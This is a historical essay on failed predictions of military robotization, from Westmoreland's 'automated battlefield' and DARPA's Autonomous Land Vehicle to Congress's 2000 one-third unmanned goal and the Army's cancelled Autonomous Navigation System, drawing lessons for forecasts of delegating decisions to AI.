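# Failed Predictions of Rapid Military Robotization, from Future Combat Systems Onward, and What They Imply for Forecasts of AI Delegation

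## Robots, remote control and delegated authority: the terms, and how a forecast is judged

Military robotization is the replacement of crewed vehicles, aircraft or soldiers with machines that carry no one. Engineers were already testing unmanned vehicles for breaching minefields during the Second World War, according to *Operational and Technical Requirements*, a chapter of a 2002 National Academies study of ground robots for the US Army. Since the late 1960s, generals, legislators and program managers, most of them American, have announced that robotization would come quickly, but it has mostly come late or in some other form. In 2000 Congress set a goal that one-third of ground combat vehicles be uncrewed by 2015, and the Army missed it. Future Combat Systems, an Army program for networked crewed and uncrewed vehicles, would have supplied many of the robots, but the Pentagon cancelled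 it in 2009. Meanwhile, drones spread through the world's armies in ways few planners had laid out.

These misses matter again because many people now expect militaries to hand decisions, including decisions to fire, to AI systems. The record of earlier forecasts about military machines can help show how likely that is. Forecasters call such a set of past cases a reference class. The comparison is only as good as the match between old cases and new, and most of the old forecasts concerned uncrewed vehicles, which is a different matter from giving a machine permission to act.

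### From remote control to delegation

Suppose a platoon sends a small truck ahead to watch a road junction. The truck carries cameras and a machine gun but no person, so it is an unmanned system. Because it moves on land, it is also an unmanned ground vehicle (UGV), a category that ranges from suitcase-sized bomb-disposal robots to robot tanks.

At first a soldier drives the truck by radio from a few kilometers back, which is called remote control or teleoperation. The soldier watches the camera picture, steers with a joystick and decides whether to shoot. This takes very little software, but it requires the soldier and a good radio link the whole time. *UGV History 101* (Gage, 1995), a survey from a Navy laboratory that built several of these machines, describes a remotely driven Humvee that the US Marine Corps tested in the late 1980s. The operators sat in a shelter on the back of a second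 Humvee, connected to the first by up to 30 km of fiber-optic cable, so the vehicle still needed a driver, but he was out of danger.

Now engineers add software that finds the road in the camera picture, so the soldier marks the junction on a map and the truck drives there. This is autonomy, the ability to carry out a task without step-by-step human control. Autonomy is specific to a task, so a truck may drive itself well while its software cannot tell a tractor from a tank. The 2002 committee rated, from 0 to 5, how much each kind of ground robot depends on various technologies. For getting from one place to another, a remotely driven vehicle scored 5 on communications and only 2 on perception, the ability to make sense of sensor data. An autonomous vehicle working alone scored 3 on communications and 5 on perception. Autonomy therefore reduces a robot's dependence on communications but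 increases its dependence on perception, and poor perception held ground robots back for decades.

Finally, the commander authorizes the truck to fire on any armored vehicle inside one square kilometer until dawn, without asking. This is delegation, a military's decision to let a machine act within set limits without a person approving each act. The truck itself may not need to change. Its software could already have been identifying armored vehicles and marking them on a screen, with a soldier pressing the button to fire.

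Official definitions mostly describe what a machine can do and omit what it has been ordered to do. The Pentagon's first directive on autonomous weapons, issued in November 2012 and reproduced at the time by the Federation of American Scientists, defined an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator". On a plain reading, a truck that could do this counts even if no commander ever lets it. In a middle arrangement, the machine starts an action while a person watches and can step in. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, quotes a passage on "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" from US targeting doctrine revised in April 2026. The drafters contrast this with current practice, in which a human initiates actions. A Pentagon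 official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously.

International negotiators have no agreed definition of a lethal autonomous weapon (Congressional Research Service, 2026). *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) finds the same lack of agreement behind the Pentagon's push to put AI into weapons. A presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 required the secretary of defense to update the directive within 90 days and review it annually thereafter, according to *Defining Autonomy*, a think-tank paper from CSIS. A forecast that "autonomous weapons" will arrive by some date may therefore come true or fail partly because of wording.

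Robotization and delegation can each occur without the other. An army with ten thousand radio-driven trucks, each with its own soldier at the controls, has robotized heavily and delegated nothing. The US Navy's Phalanx gun, by contrast, is mounted on crewed ships but has an automatic mode in which, once the crew switches it on, it fires on incoming missiles without anyone approving each shot. US policy also covers delegation without robots. The 2023 version of the Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* applies to guided munitions capable of automated target selection, which few people would count as robot soldiers.

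### Goals, plans and forecasts

A goal is what someone thinks should happen, a plan is what someone has funded and scheduled, and a forecast is what someone expects to happen. People discussing military robots often confuse the three. For example, lists of failed predictions often include the goal Congress set in 2000, although the legislators who voted for it were not formally predicting anything.

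How much a miss counts against the people involved depends on whether they set a goal, made a plan or gave a forecast. A legislator might set a target of one-third because he privately expects the Army to reach one-tenth and thinks a lower target would get him one-twentieth. If the Army reaches one-tenth, it has missed the goal, but his expectation was right. A missed plan is stronger evidence of misjudgment, because anyone who schedules a prototype for a given year is at least claiming that the money and the engineering will suffice. Still, planners can blame a budget cut, sometimes fairly. A forecaster who said flatly that something would happen by a certain date has much less excuse for being wrong.

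Officials who defend a goal usually end up calling it achievable, which makes it a forecast. A forecaster who gave an event a 30 percent chance was not wrong just because it didn't happen, and only a long run of such forecasts can show whether the percentages were accurate. Almost all the forecasters in the older military cases gave a year instead of a percentage, and the natural reading is that they thought the event more likely than not by then.

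### How to score a forecast

Even a clean forecast needs a test, and for military robots there are several to choose from.

One is whether the technology works. The usual measure is the technology readiness level (TRL), which runs from 1 for a basic principle to 9 for a technology proven in real missions. The 2002 committee set its threshold at TRL 6, where a technology is robust enough to start developing a system around it. Much depends on the trial conditions, since a vehicle can reach an impressive speed on a course its own engineers chose that it might not reach elsewhere.

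Another test is whether an army fields the system in large numbers. That requires someone to want it, pay for it and find a place for it in a unit. In the United States this normally begins with a validated requirement, the military's formal statement that it needs a capability. Programs can fail at this stage even when the technology works. In 2002 the Army already called unmanned vehicles a key part of Future Combat Systems, but the committee wrote that it "could find no specific operational requirements" for ground robots in that program. It had to invent example missions to have something to assess.

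The last test is whether commanders and politicians trust the machine to act. The committee noted that some military officials were concerned about using ground robots on lethal missions. It contrasted these robots with aerial drones, which the military had studied and tested for more than 40 years. In the committee's view, users gained the confidence to push drone technology further after drones succeeded in a lethal role in the war in Afghanistan, then under way.

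The armed ground robots of the 1980s did well technically but failed for other reasons. According to Gage, the Army's Missile Command began looking in 1982 for a way to let a soldier fire an anti-tank missile without having the launcher on his shoulder. The contractor Grumman built a prototype in 1984 that fired missiles by remote control, and another company's vehicle fired both missiles and a machine gun in 1985. The Army then bought prototypes of a small remotely driven anti-tank platform from two firms. In December 1987 Congress prohibited mounting weapons on robots. The Army switched the platform to reconnaissance and changed the "Anti-Armor" in its name to "All-Purpose".

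The ban did not end the demonstrations. The Marines' remotely driven Humvee fired a .50-caliber machine gun in a series of trials that began in May 1988, and in September 1989 the Army and Marine vehicles together marked targets with lasers for Hellfire missiles and Copperhead artillery rounds. A 1982 forecast that soldiers would be able to fire weapons from robots within a few years would therefore have been correct, but a forecast that the Army would field such robots in large numbers by 1990 would have been wrong. Congress imposed the ban even though a human made every decision to fire and nobody was proposing to delegate it, which suggests that political resistance to armed robots begins before the robots are autonomous.

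### Earlier rounds

In 1969 General William Westmoreland, the Army's chief of staff and a former US commander in Vietnam, made the first famous forecast of this kind, saying in a speech that "no more than 10 years should separate us from the automated battlefield". *Gen. Westmoreland on the Army of the Future*, the text of the speech, describes sensors, data links and automated fire control, by which enemy forces would be "located, tracked, and targeted almost instantaneously", and hardly mentions vehicles. Westmoreland still wanted mobile combat troops and skilled soldiers, and he wanted the system to help commanders decide. His forecast was conditional on "cooperative effort", which he was asking his audience from industry and the universities to provide.

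Westmoreland's date had little of a schedule behind it. A hostile article in the Oregon Daily Emerald (1972), a student newspaper, pointed out that the project had no budget line of its own, no prime contractor, no central project office and no public timetable, so nobody could say it was late. This was a little unfair, since Westmoreland had announced a systems manager on the Army staff and a test facility at Fort Hood. The spending was hard to trace, but a Senate subcommittee worked out in November 1970 that Congress had appropriated $3.25 billion. The sensors detected movement in Vietnam but could not show who was moving. Senator William Proxmire complained that they did not distinguish soldiers from women and children, and a general told the subcommittee that, in his experience, commanders in doubt would hold their fire. The integrated system did not appear by 1979. Reynolds (2022), in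 *Seeing, Knowing, and Deciding*, compares Westmoreland's phrases with those in a 2022 Pentagon command strategy and finds them nearly interchangeable.

In 1969, ground robots were far from ready for battle. The leading one was Shakey, a wheeled laboratory machine in California that pushed blocks around a room. The historical appendix of the National Research Council's *Technology Development for Army Unmanned Ground Vehicles* (2002) reports that each forward move covered a few meters and took about an hour, mostly to process the camera image. The next big push came in 1983, when DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, started the Strategic Computing program. One of its showpieces was the Autonomous Land Vehicle, an eight-wheeled truck full of computers. DARPA's planners specified target speeds and the years they expected to reach them, which makes this plan easier to check than most.

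| Terrain | DARPA's plan of 1983 | What the vehicle did |
|---|---|---|
| Road | up to 10 km/h in 1985 | 3 km/h in 1985, 10 km/h in 1986 |
| Road | 80 km/h by 1990 | 20 km/h at best, in 1987 |
| Cross-country | up to 5 km/h in 1987, 10 km/h by 1989 | 3.5 to 5 km/h in trials of 1987–88 |

The vehicle met the early milestones roughly on time or a year late. It missed the later ones by a wide margin, partly because the team turned from roads to open country in 1987. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University trained a small neural network on a human driver's steering, and by 1991 it was driving a different vehicle on roads at more than 80 km/h. Counting any American vehicle and judging only by speed, the planners were off by about a year. But they had also asked for obstacle avoidance and a vehicle that could cope with changing light and poor roads.

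The cross-country figures should be discounted more heavily. The engineers picked routes without obstacles too small for the sensors to detect, and the vehicle completed about 75 percent of its runs. The National Research Council warned that such speeds do not show how a robot would perform on unknown ground. A person in a pickup truck drove the same course at 10 km/h. Reynolds, citing the historian Emma Salisbury, blames both technical problems and a shortage of money for the wider program's failure to deliver what it promised.

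The military had started so many separate remote-control projects that Congress stepped in. In the defense budget for fiscal year 1990, it ordered the Pentagon to bring all ground-robot work under the Office of the Secretary of Defense. The new joint office concentrated on one product, a Tactical Unmanned Ground Vehicle for the Army and Marines, and bought 14 stand-in vehicles so that troops could try out the idea. Soldiers and Marines first used them at a California base in early 1992. The vehicles handled woods and muddy slopes well but could not cross deep ditches, and their sensors took up the whole payload. In 1995 Gage found the main program still going through formal acquisition. Two years later the Army published a list of the capabilities it wanted for the future. The 2002 committee found few references to unmanned ground systems in that list, mostly for intelligence, logistics,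 finding explosives and clearing mines.

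## Congress's goal of 2000: one-third of deep-strike aircraft and ground combat vehicles unmanned

In 2000, while the Army's plans still gave ground robots a minor role, Senator John Warner set out to make the armed forces buy them in quantity. Warner, a Virginia Republican and former Navy secretary, chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee. According to Government Executive's *Senate chairman pushes unmanned warfare* (2000), he wanted one-third of the aircraft that attack targets far behind enemy lines to be unmanned by 2010, and one-third of ground combat vehicles by 2015.

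Warner's main argument was about casualties. He counted almost half a million Americans killed in the Second World War, more than 35,000 in Korea, more than 50,000 in Vietnam, and none in combat in Kosovo during NATO's 1999 air war against Yugoslavia. He concluded that the country would never again accept losses on the old scale, and that machines should therefore take the most dangerous missions. He described the public's attitude to its soldiers as "don't let any of them get hurt". This was also a forecast, and a doubtful one. American forces later fought for years in Afghanistan and Iraq and lost thousands of soldiers, far fewer than in Vietnam but far more than Warner's reading of Kosovo suggested the public would bear.

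Warner also hoped that advanced equipment would attract recruits. He wanted DARPA to develop the machines, partly because of a story from James Schlesinger, defense secretary in the mid-1970s. Schlesinger said the Air Force had resisted stealth aircraft simply because DARPA had the technology and the Air Force did not. Warner seems to have concluded that the services needed a push from outside. He admitted that his dates "are a challenge" and said that somebody like him occasionally had to fire a shotgun "into the heavens" to get attention.

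The goal seems to have been set without much expectation of meeting it on time. A post on Military.com, *Senators Love Robots* (2006), claimed that nobody had expected it to be met literally. That goes too far, because several people in a position to know made optimistic forecasts in 2000. Paul Hoeper, the Army's top weapons buyer, said that developing unmanned ground vehicles by 2015 would not be a problem. Philip Condit, the head of Boeing, thought engineers could develop and test unmanned bombers and tanks without much difficulty. Kent Kresa, the head of the contractor Northrop Grumman, argued that the technology was ahead of the military's will to use it. A senator had Kresa's article, *For Unmanned Systems, the Time Has Come* (2000), printed in the Congressional Record.

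All three men worked for organizations that stood to gain from the money, and none of them saw engineering as the main obstacle. Kresa thought it was a lack of determination. Condit thought it was the cost of mass-producing the machines while the Air Force and Navy were paying for three new crewed fighters. Hoeper worried about tactics. He said that Civil War generals had accurate rifled cannon, observers in balloons and the telegraph, everything they needed to hit a distant target from safety, but still rolled their guns up to the front line as Napoleon had done. He expected soldiers to use robots like crewed vehicles at first, until "some bright captain or lieutenant colonel" worked out something better.

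The Army liked the proposal because unmanned vehicles could be far lighter. Much of a tank's weight is armor to protect the people inside. General Eric Shinseki, the Army's chief of staff, had promised a lighter force that could reach a distant war quickly, and Army leaders thought unmanned combat vehicles fitted his plan. Air Force pilots needed more reassurance. Les Brownlee, the committee's staff director, told Air Force leaders that the proposal was meant to make crewed aircraft safer and more lethal. One idea was a two-seat F-22 fighter whose second crew member would control an unmanned aircraft flying alongside and fire its weapons.

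### What Congress enacted

The proposal became section 220 of the *Floyd D. Spence National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2001*, which took effect on October 30, 2000. The section made it "a goal of the Armed Forces" to field "unmanned, remotely controlled technology" so that one-third of "the aircraft in the operational deep strike force aircraft fleet" would be unmanned by 2010 and one-third of "the operational ground combat vehicles" by 2015.

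Congress set the targets as a goal, with no penalty for missing them and no money withheld from services that fell behind. The section's only firm requirement was that the secretary of defense deliver a report by January 31, 2001, three months after enactment. The report had to include schedules and funding for demonstrations and a detailed estimate of costs through 2030. The Army also had to explain how it would move from its planned strategy for buying Future Combat Systems to one "capable of meeting the goal". The drafters evidently thought the Army's existing plan would miss it.

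Warner's committee later proposed a stronger requirement in its version of the 2007 defense bill. According to *Senators Love Robots*, the Pentagon would have to give preference to joint unmanned systems, meaning ones the services share, whenever it acquired a new system. Anyone starting a crewed program would first need a certification that an unmanned system could not do the job. Such a rule requires a justification for each new crewed aircraft or vehicle, whereas a service could ignore the 2000 goal for years without breaking any rule.

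The goal also did not require delegation. It called for remotely controlled technology, so the Army could have met it with tanks that soldiers steered and fired by radio. In a separate definition, Congress also allowed autonomous and semi-autonomous machines, provided that troops could deploy them, give them new tasks, recover them and send them out again. That definition excludes cruise missiles, and it would exclude the one-way attack drones that have since become common, which crash into their targets.

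The definitions made both targets much narrower than the operative sentence suggests. The aircraft fleet consisted of the F-117 and B-2 stealth aircraft planned for 2010, plus at least 30 unmanned combat aircraft able to get through working air defenses. Older bombers such as the B-52 and ordinary fighters did not count. Thirty unmanned aircraft would have been enough to make up a third of a fleet with 60 crewed ones. The Air Force had fewer than a hundred F-117s and B-2s, so the target required fewer than 50 new unmanned aircraft.

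Congress's goal for ground combat vehicles covered only those the Army bought through Future Combat Systems, not the thousands of crewed tanks and infantry carriers it already owned. If the program had delivered 200 crewed vehicles and 100 robots, the Army could have met the goal while keeping all its Abrams tanks.

These limits were added late. The bill that the U.S. Senate passed in the summer of 2000 set the targets for the deep-strike aircraft and ground combat vehicles "of the Armed Forces", without such definitions. The narrower version suited the Army because its planners could meet the target by choosing the mix of vehicles in one program that existed only on paper.

 

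### The money

Warner had planned to put $200 million to $300 million into the budget for his initiative. In May 2000 the Senate Armed Services Committee (2000) announced that it had added $246.3 million. The final bill that House and Senate negotiators settled on in October included $146.0 million, according to the committee's release, *Senate and House Complete Conference on National Defense Authorization Bill* (2000).

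| Step in 2000 | Aircraft, by 2010 | Ground combat vehicles, by 2015 | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warner's plan, March | one-third of deep-strike aircraft | one-third | $200–300 million |
| Committee's bill, May | one-third of operational deep-strike aircraft | one-third | $246.3 million added |
| Senate's bill, summer | one-third of the armed forces' deep-strike aircraft | one-third of the armed forces' vehicles | $200 million reserved for DARPA programs |
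| Committee's account of the final bill, October 6 | no share given | no share given | $146.0 million added |
| Law, October 30 | one-third of a fleet of F-117s, B-2s and at least 30 unmanned aircraft | one-third of Future Combat Systems vehicles | $100 million reserved for DARPA programs |

In the last column, sums listed as added are what the committee or the negotiators put in to speed up the technology, and sums listed as reserved are what the bill or the law set aside within DARPA's budget for its joint programs with the services. All of them are authorizations, which permit spending, while a separate appropriations act provides the money.

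Even the full $146.0 million addition was less than half of one percent of the $38.9 billion the negotiators authorized for military research, development and testing that year. It might have paid for demonstrations, but section 220 did not provide for the "phenomenal rate" of spending that Condit had warned would be needed to buy unmanned bombers and tanks in quantity.

### How later accounts changed the goal

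Few people who cite the goal describe it as Congress enacted it, and some of the confusion began before the law existed. Inside Defense reported that Warner told Defense Secretary William Cohen at a budget hearing that he wanted to replace one-third of tactical aircraft and ground combat vehicles within 10 years. That was probably an early version of the plan, and it may be why some people remember 2010 as the date for both aircraft and ground vehicles. By the end of March 2000, Cole (2000) reported in *Warplanes* that Warner was asking for one-third of all US military aircraft and vehicles to be combat drones by 2015.

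The committee added to the confusion. In its May release it said it had "directed" the Pentagon to develop and field unmanned systems aggressively, although the bill only set a goal. In October it kept both dates but left out the one-third share, so a reader could think that having one robot tank in 2015 would meet the goal.

Later accounts mostly made the goal larger or stricter. The otherwise careful 2002 National Academies study said Congress had required at least one of every three future Army systems to be unmanned. *Senators Love Robots* applied the fraction to all military air and ground vehicles. The Pentagon's joint robotics office (RS JPO) cited section 220 in its *UGS Roadmap Addendum* (2012) but still described the target as one-third of "all ground systems". FedScoop (2020) gave it as 30 percent of all Army vehicles. Air & Space Forces Magazine (2001) instead understated the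 goal, reporting only Warner's belief that a third of deep-strike aircraft "could be" unmanned within 10 years.

A Congressional Research Service report on naval unmanned vehicles (2006) quotes verbatim the sentence that sets the goal. Anyone who reads that sentence alone will assume it covers every ground combat vehicle in the armed forces, because the limits are in a separate subsection of the law.

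These errors bias the record of failed predictions. A mandate to remove the drivers from a third of all Army vehicles would have been absurdly ambitious, and we could learn a lot about its backers' judgment from its failure. The actual goal was much more modest. It covered the mix of vehicles in one future program, so we can learn less from its failure.

### The ground half

In October 2007, Aviation Week reported that, according to senators, the Army still believed it would meet the goal on the current schedule of Future Combat Systems. The report, carried in BATTLESPACE Updates' *Unmanned Systems Update* (2007), used the narrow reading of the goal, which covered only vehicles bought through that program. The Senate Armed Services Committee was less sure, and listed propulsion, navigation, reliability and the way soldiers control the machines as significant technical challenges. It authorized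 an extra $12 million for ground robots, part of it for vehicles that could maneuver at useful speeds with minimal human intervention, more autonomy than the remote control described in the text of 2000.

Two years later the Pentagon cancelled Future Combat Systems. Read literally, the ground goal then became meaningless, because it called for a third of the program's vehicles to be unmanned and the Army would no longer get that family of vehicles. Officials did not use this excuse. In 2012, three years after the cancellation and three years before the deadline, the robotics office wrote that it was "poised to be the lead" in implementing the goal. The claim appeared in a passage about the need for investment in unmanned systems, and a target set by Congress is useful in a budget argument even if no one expects to reach it.

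As the deadline approached, Heidi Shyu, then the Army's acquisition chief, acknowledged that the Army would fall well short. Defense Daily's *Army UGVs Must Meet 'Specific' Roles, Official Says* quotes her calling the target "pretty aggressive". She said it had proved too expensive and technically difficult. She added that robots had been useful for certain missions, such as neutralizing roadside bombs.

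Shyu held the same kind of post that Hoeper had held in 2000, and her account contradicts his forecast that development would be no problem. Condit was right about the expense but wrong about how easily engineers would solve the technical problems. Kresa's complaint about weak determination is harder to judge, because the Army put robots at the center of its largest modernization program, but its commitment did not outlast the program. Hoeper's worry about tactics was never properly tested, since the Army did not field enough robotic combat vehicles for any captain to experiment with.

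The robots that did reach soldiers were mostly small and did defensive work. In *An Analysis of the First Fifteen Years of the Department of Defense*, McMillan and McPhee (2014), two Army officers at the Naval Postgraduate School, reviewed the Pentagon's master plans for ground robots from 1991 to 2004. They found that schedules slipped and that the military created these machines for force protection, or keeping its own troops safe, more than for any other purpose. Congress's goal concerned combat vehicles, so the programs producing robots had a different purpose from the start.

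More money would probably not have been enough. Five years after the deadline, Lieutenant Colonel Chris Lowrance of the Army's AI Task Force told FedScoop that the problem of operating in cities, where a machine constantly encounters things its training data did not include, was "not solved". Margarita Konaev, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, said in the same article that freeing a commander from supervising every truck leaves someone further down the chain of command with more to think about. The staffing reductions that make robots attractive may therefore be smaller in practice than on paper.

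### The air half

The air goal had a better starting point because Boeing was already developing an Unmanned Combat Air Vehicle to attack anti-aircraft sites. The aircraft would bomb the same sites repeatedly so that a country like Iraq could not repair them between raids by crewed aircraft. In section 220, Congress told the Navy to look for a version that could fly from aircraft carriers and share as much as possible with the Air Force's. Congress also asked how soon the Air Force could move its program from demonstration into full development and purchase.

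The two services combined their efforts in a joint program, and senior officials gave it a lot of attention. The Office of the Secretary of Defense (2005) reported that the program's executive committee had met six times in the previous year. But by 2010, no publicly known unmanned aircraft in service met the definition. The Air Force had retired the F-117 in 2008, leaving about 20 B-2s, so the shortfall was ten aircraft if the one-third goal is applied to the fleet actually flying, and at least 30 under the law's requirement.

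Drones still spread quickly, but for other missions. The Congressional Research Service's *Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* says the wars in Kosovo in 1999, Afghanistan in 2001 and Iraq in 2003 showed many people what unmanned aircraft could and could not do. The armed Predators that became famous in those wars were slow propeller aircraft that did well where the enemy had few working air defenses. Warner's goal was for aircraft that could survive where those defenses were intact.

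Section 221, which follows the one-third goal in the law, gave the Pentagon more specific instructions. It required a demonstration of Global Hawk, a large high-altitude surveillance drone, in the fight against drug smuggling. Congress set aside $18 million and told the Pentagon to start by March 1, 2001, use existing technology, involve two named military commands and report within 45 days of finishing. By April 2001 a Global Hawk had flown 8,600 miles nonstop from California to Australia, as Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. This was a much easier task than building an unmanned stealth bomber, so the comparison is a poor test of whether specific instructions work better than distant targets. Global Hawk's progress does fit the wider pattern of drones advancing fastest in surveillance, where the military had used them for decades.

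### One-third of what?

Because the goal was a fraction, whether it was met depends heavily on which machines are counted. For example, a brigade with 300 crewed combat vehicles and 150 suitcase-sized robots for inspecting bombs would meet the target if each machine counted as one "ground system", as in the robotics office's wording, since a third of its systems would be unmanned. If only combat vehicles counted, the unmanned share would be zero.

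The same is true of aircraft. A force with 20 stealth bombers and ten hand-launched scout drones is one-third unmanned by number of aircraft, but entirely crewed when measured by bombs carried or by the ability to attack a defended target. Small drones are cheap, so an army can quickly raise its unmanned share by buying more of them, without replacing any pilots. The United States could therefore have nearly met the broadest versions of Warner's goal in the air while completely failing to meet the goal in section 220.

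Warner said he wanted to keep Americans out of the most dangerous missions, but none of these fractions measures that. Roadside bombs caused more than 70 percent of US casualties in Iraq, according to the Heritage Foundation, and small robots helped soldiers deal with them from a distance. Those robots did some of the work he had in mind, but none counted toward the goal under the law's definition.

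## Driverless army vehicles: the 2002 expert timetable and the navigation system cancelled in 2011

Congress had asked only for remotely controlled vehicles. Operating a third of its new vehicles remotely would protect the crews, but the Army would still have to transport and feed nearly as many people. Army planners therefore wanted vehicles that could drive themselves, and in 2001 they asked the National Research Council when the technology would be ready.

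In 2002 the committee gave a separate year for each of four grades of autonomy and stated its assumptions. The last date was fiscal year 2025, which ended in September 2025, so all four can now be checked.

### Four vehicles and four dates

For each grade the committee described one example vehicle.

The Searcher was a small robot that a soldier would steer through buildings and tunnels. As the National Academies described it, one soldier could carry it, and it could climb stairs, search every room of a ten-story building on its own power, and right itself after a fall.

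The Donkey was a cargo carrier that would follow a person or a vehicle by driving from one electronic marker to the next. Because the leader had already crossed the ground, a passable route presumably existed, and the Donkey would only have to pick a path between markers. It would still have to track its leader, work at night and detect a person lying in the way. One operator was to look after five Donkeys.

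The Wingman would accompany a crewed vehicle and receive a task instead of a route. It would have to choose an observation post with good cover and tell friendly combat vehicles from enemy ones. The benchmark was to survive about as well as a crewed vehicle on the same mission.

The Hunter-Killer was a team of networked robots, with larger machines carrying smaller ones. The committee illustrated it with a story set in June 2025, in which ten robots guard a mountain pass in Central Asia, wait four days and destroy an infiltrating force. In the story, humans and robots decide together to open fire. The committee thought total autonomy unlikely even in the long run and advised the Army not to aim for it.

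| Vehicle | How it drives | Speed required | Technology ready (fiscal year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searcher | soldier steers it | a running soldier's pace | 2005 |
| Donkey | follows a leader | 40 km/h | 2009 |
| Wingman | finds its own way to carry out a task | 100 km/h | 2015 |
| Hunter-Killer | the same, as part of a networked team | 120 km/h | 2025 |

"Ready" here means TRL 6, a prototype that works in realistic conditions, which is well short of vehicles in ordinary units. The National Research Council called these the most optimistic dates from a purely engineering point of view. They were based on the assumptions that the Army would fill every gap in the technology on time, including the risky ones, that each vehicle would build on the one before, and that the Army would know from the start what it wanted a Hunter-Killer to do. The 2015 date for the Wingman is therefore closer to the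 earliest it could be ready than to a prediction of when it would be.

An Army task force that included the committee's chair and three of its members was less guarded. It concluded in early 2002 that the Army should be able to add a follower vehicle to Future Combat Systems by 2009 and a networked autonomous vehicle by 2025. Someone who read only those conclusions would have taken them for ordinary forecasts.

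The National Research Council committee also saw no basis for highly autonomous vehicles in the first version of Future Combat Systems, which the Army wanted in service around 2010. It doubted that all the technologies for a follower would reach TRL 6 between 2003 and 2006, when the Army had to choose what went into that version. Without progress in perception and tactical skills, it warned, each vehicle would probably take four or more people to operate and maintain, as small drones did. It expected the ratio of people to vehicles to approach one to one only in 2025 or later.

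### Why open country is harder than a road

Road driving alone would have been useful, since Army mission plans put 70 to 85 percent of movement on primary or secondary roads. By 2002 engineers had made good progress on highways. According to the National Research Council, lane-tracking systems had covered about 500,000 miles and could hold a lane at 65 mph (105 km/h). Highways are flat and have painted lines, so the software mostly has to find those lines in an image. Driving software did much worse in cities, where the best pedestrian detectors still missed at least one person in twenty.

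Off-road terrain has no marked route, so the software has to judge whether the vehicle can cross each patch of ground ahead. Cameras and laser scanners measure shape and color, which don't reliably show whether an object is solid. Tall grass can look like a wall even though the vehicle can drive through it, and it can hide a rock that could wreck an axle.

The Army's Demo III trials, which began in 1999, repeatedly ran into this problem. The test vehicles weighed about 3,400 pounds and could cross roughly the same ground as a Humvee. At Aberdeen, Maryland, in September 1999, they used pairs of cameras to judge distance. The software classified clumps of tall grass as obstacles and steered around them. The vehicles fell short of a modest goal of 10 mph off-road and could not reliably detect ditches.

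By October 2000, at Fort Knox, engineers had added a laser scanner. The software now treated the tops of the grass as the ground, so it registered open land beyond the grass as a drop, and the vehicles avoided that land. They also drove into dead ends because the scanner's range was too short to detect gaps in a line of trees.

A later demonstration at Fort Indiantown Gap, Pennsylvania, went better. The vehicles crossed kilometers of rough country with only general instructions from an operator, often with a speed limit of 20 km/h. Committee members who watched in November 2001 noticed that progress was smooth partly because the vehicles drove straight through brush that the team already knew hid nothing solid, whereas nobody would have checked the brush on a battlefield.

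Clinton Kelly, a committee member and an executive at the contractor SAIC, explained to Ackerman (2004), in *Perception Guides the Future of Automatons*, why speed makes all of this harder. A faster vehicle needs more room to stop, so it must detect obstacles from farther away. It must also detect smaller ones, because a rock that a Humvee rolls over at walking pace can damage it at 40 mph. The first three columns below are converted from Kelly's figures for a Humvee. The last column is calculated from the spacing of the Demo III scanner's laser beams, which were about half a degree apart, or 9 cm for every 10 meters of distance.

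| Speed | Distance needed to stop | Smallest obstacle that matters | Laser beams that land across it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8–16 km/h | 5–8 m | 30 cm | 4 to 7 |
| 32 km/h | 18 m | 15 cm | about 1 |
| 64 km/h | 34 m | 10 cm | about one-third |

At 64 km/h, a scan would miss a dangerous rock about two times in three at the distance where the vehicle must start braking. In practice the miss rate would be higher, because the scanner could not reliably measure the ground more than 20 meters ahead. Human eyesight is about 30 times sharper than the scanner. Engineers could pack the beams closer together, but this would narrow the scanner's field of view, and the vehicle needs a wide view because it may have to swerve.

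Ditches are harder to detect than rocks because no part of them rises above the ground. Suppose a vehicle with a scanner 60 cm above flat ground approaches a ditch one meter wide. From 18 meters away, the stopping distance at 32 km/h, only the top 3 cm of the far wall is in the scanner's line of sight. With the scanner at 1.5 meters, roughly the minimum height Kelly recommended, about 8 cm is. Both are less than the gap between neighboring beams at that range.

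These limits mattered to whether soldiers would want the vehicles. One Army program aimed for daytime speeds of 40 mph on roads and 20 mph off them, and 10 mph at night. According to Kelly, infantry exercises showed that a unit might move at 50 or 60 mph, so a robot that met every target would still fall behind.

The committee found no evidence that existing perception technology could support a militarily useful cross-country drive at useful speed in combat. It wanted a small, focused team under one manager to work on the problem. Kelly thought about $10 million a year for five years would be enough for "astounding progress" if the team stayed together.

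### The Autonomous Navigation System

The Army instead made self-driving part of Future Combat Systems. From 2003, General Dynamics Robotic Systems developed an Autonomous Navigation System, a package of sensors, computers and software that the Army planned to install on as many as 13 types of crewed and uncrewed vehicles. It was supposed to let a vehicle follow a road, another vehicle or a walking soldier, and a person could also steer the vehicle remotely.

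When the Army began cancelling the program's vehicles in 2009, officials kept the navigation system and reassigned it to a planned robot, the Multi-Mission Unmanned Ground Vehicle, which was valued mainly for its potential to counter roadside bombs in Iraq and Afghanistan. In 2011 the Army cancelled both. The leaders of a House subcommittee asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, what the Army had lost, and GAO answered in *Cancellation of the Army's Autonomous Navigation System* (2012).

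The Army and General Dynamics agreed that about 90 percent of the hardware and 75 percent of the software was complete. General Dynamics had completed the first of three software phases, each adding more autonomy, mostly completed the second and started the third. The system could avoid obstacles and follow a vehicle or a set route over varied ground at moderate speed. It could not yet do so at the speeds the Army required, and work on following a soldier safely was unfinished.

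The 75 percent figure therefore overstates how close the system was to completion. Engineers had done the easier parts first, and GAO warned that the remaining software might be slow and expensive to develop. The committee had already identified high speed and people on foot as the problems in 2002, so nine years of work had not removed the main obstacles.

There was also no independent check on what the system could do, because independent testers normally get a system shortly before production and this one never got that far. General Dynamics and the Army had demonstrated it on nine vehicles, but not on the Future Combat Systems vehicles it was meant for, which were not available.

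Before cancelling the system in 2011, the Army gave a "Red Team" of robotics experts 10 days to compare it with six military and commercial alternatives, including a Marine Corps cargo vehicle, an Army convoy project and Google's driverless car. The team concluded that the Army's system offered nothing unique in basic navigation and that the Army could not justify spending more on it without a requirement for it.

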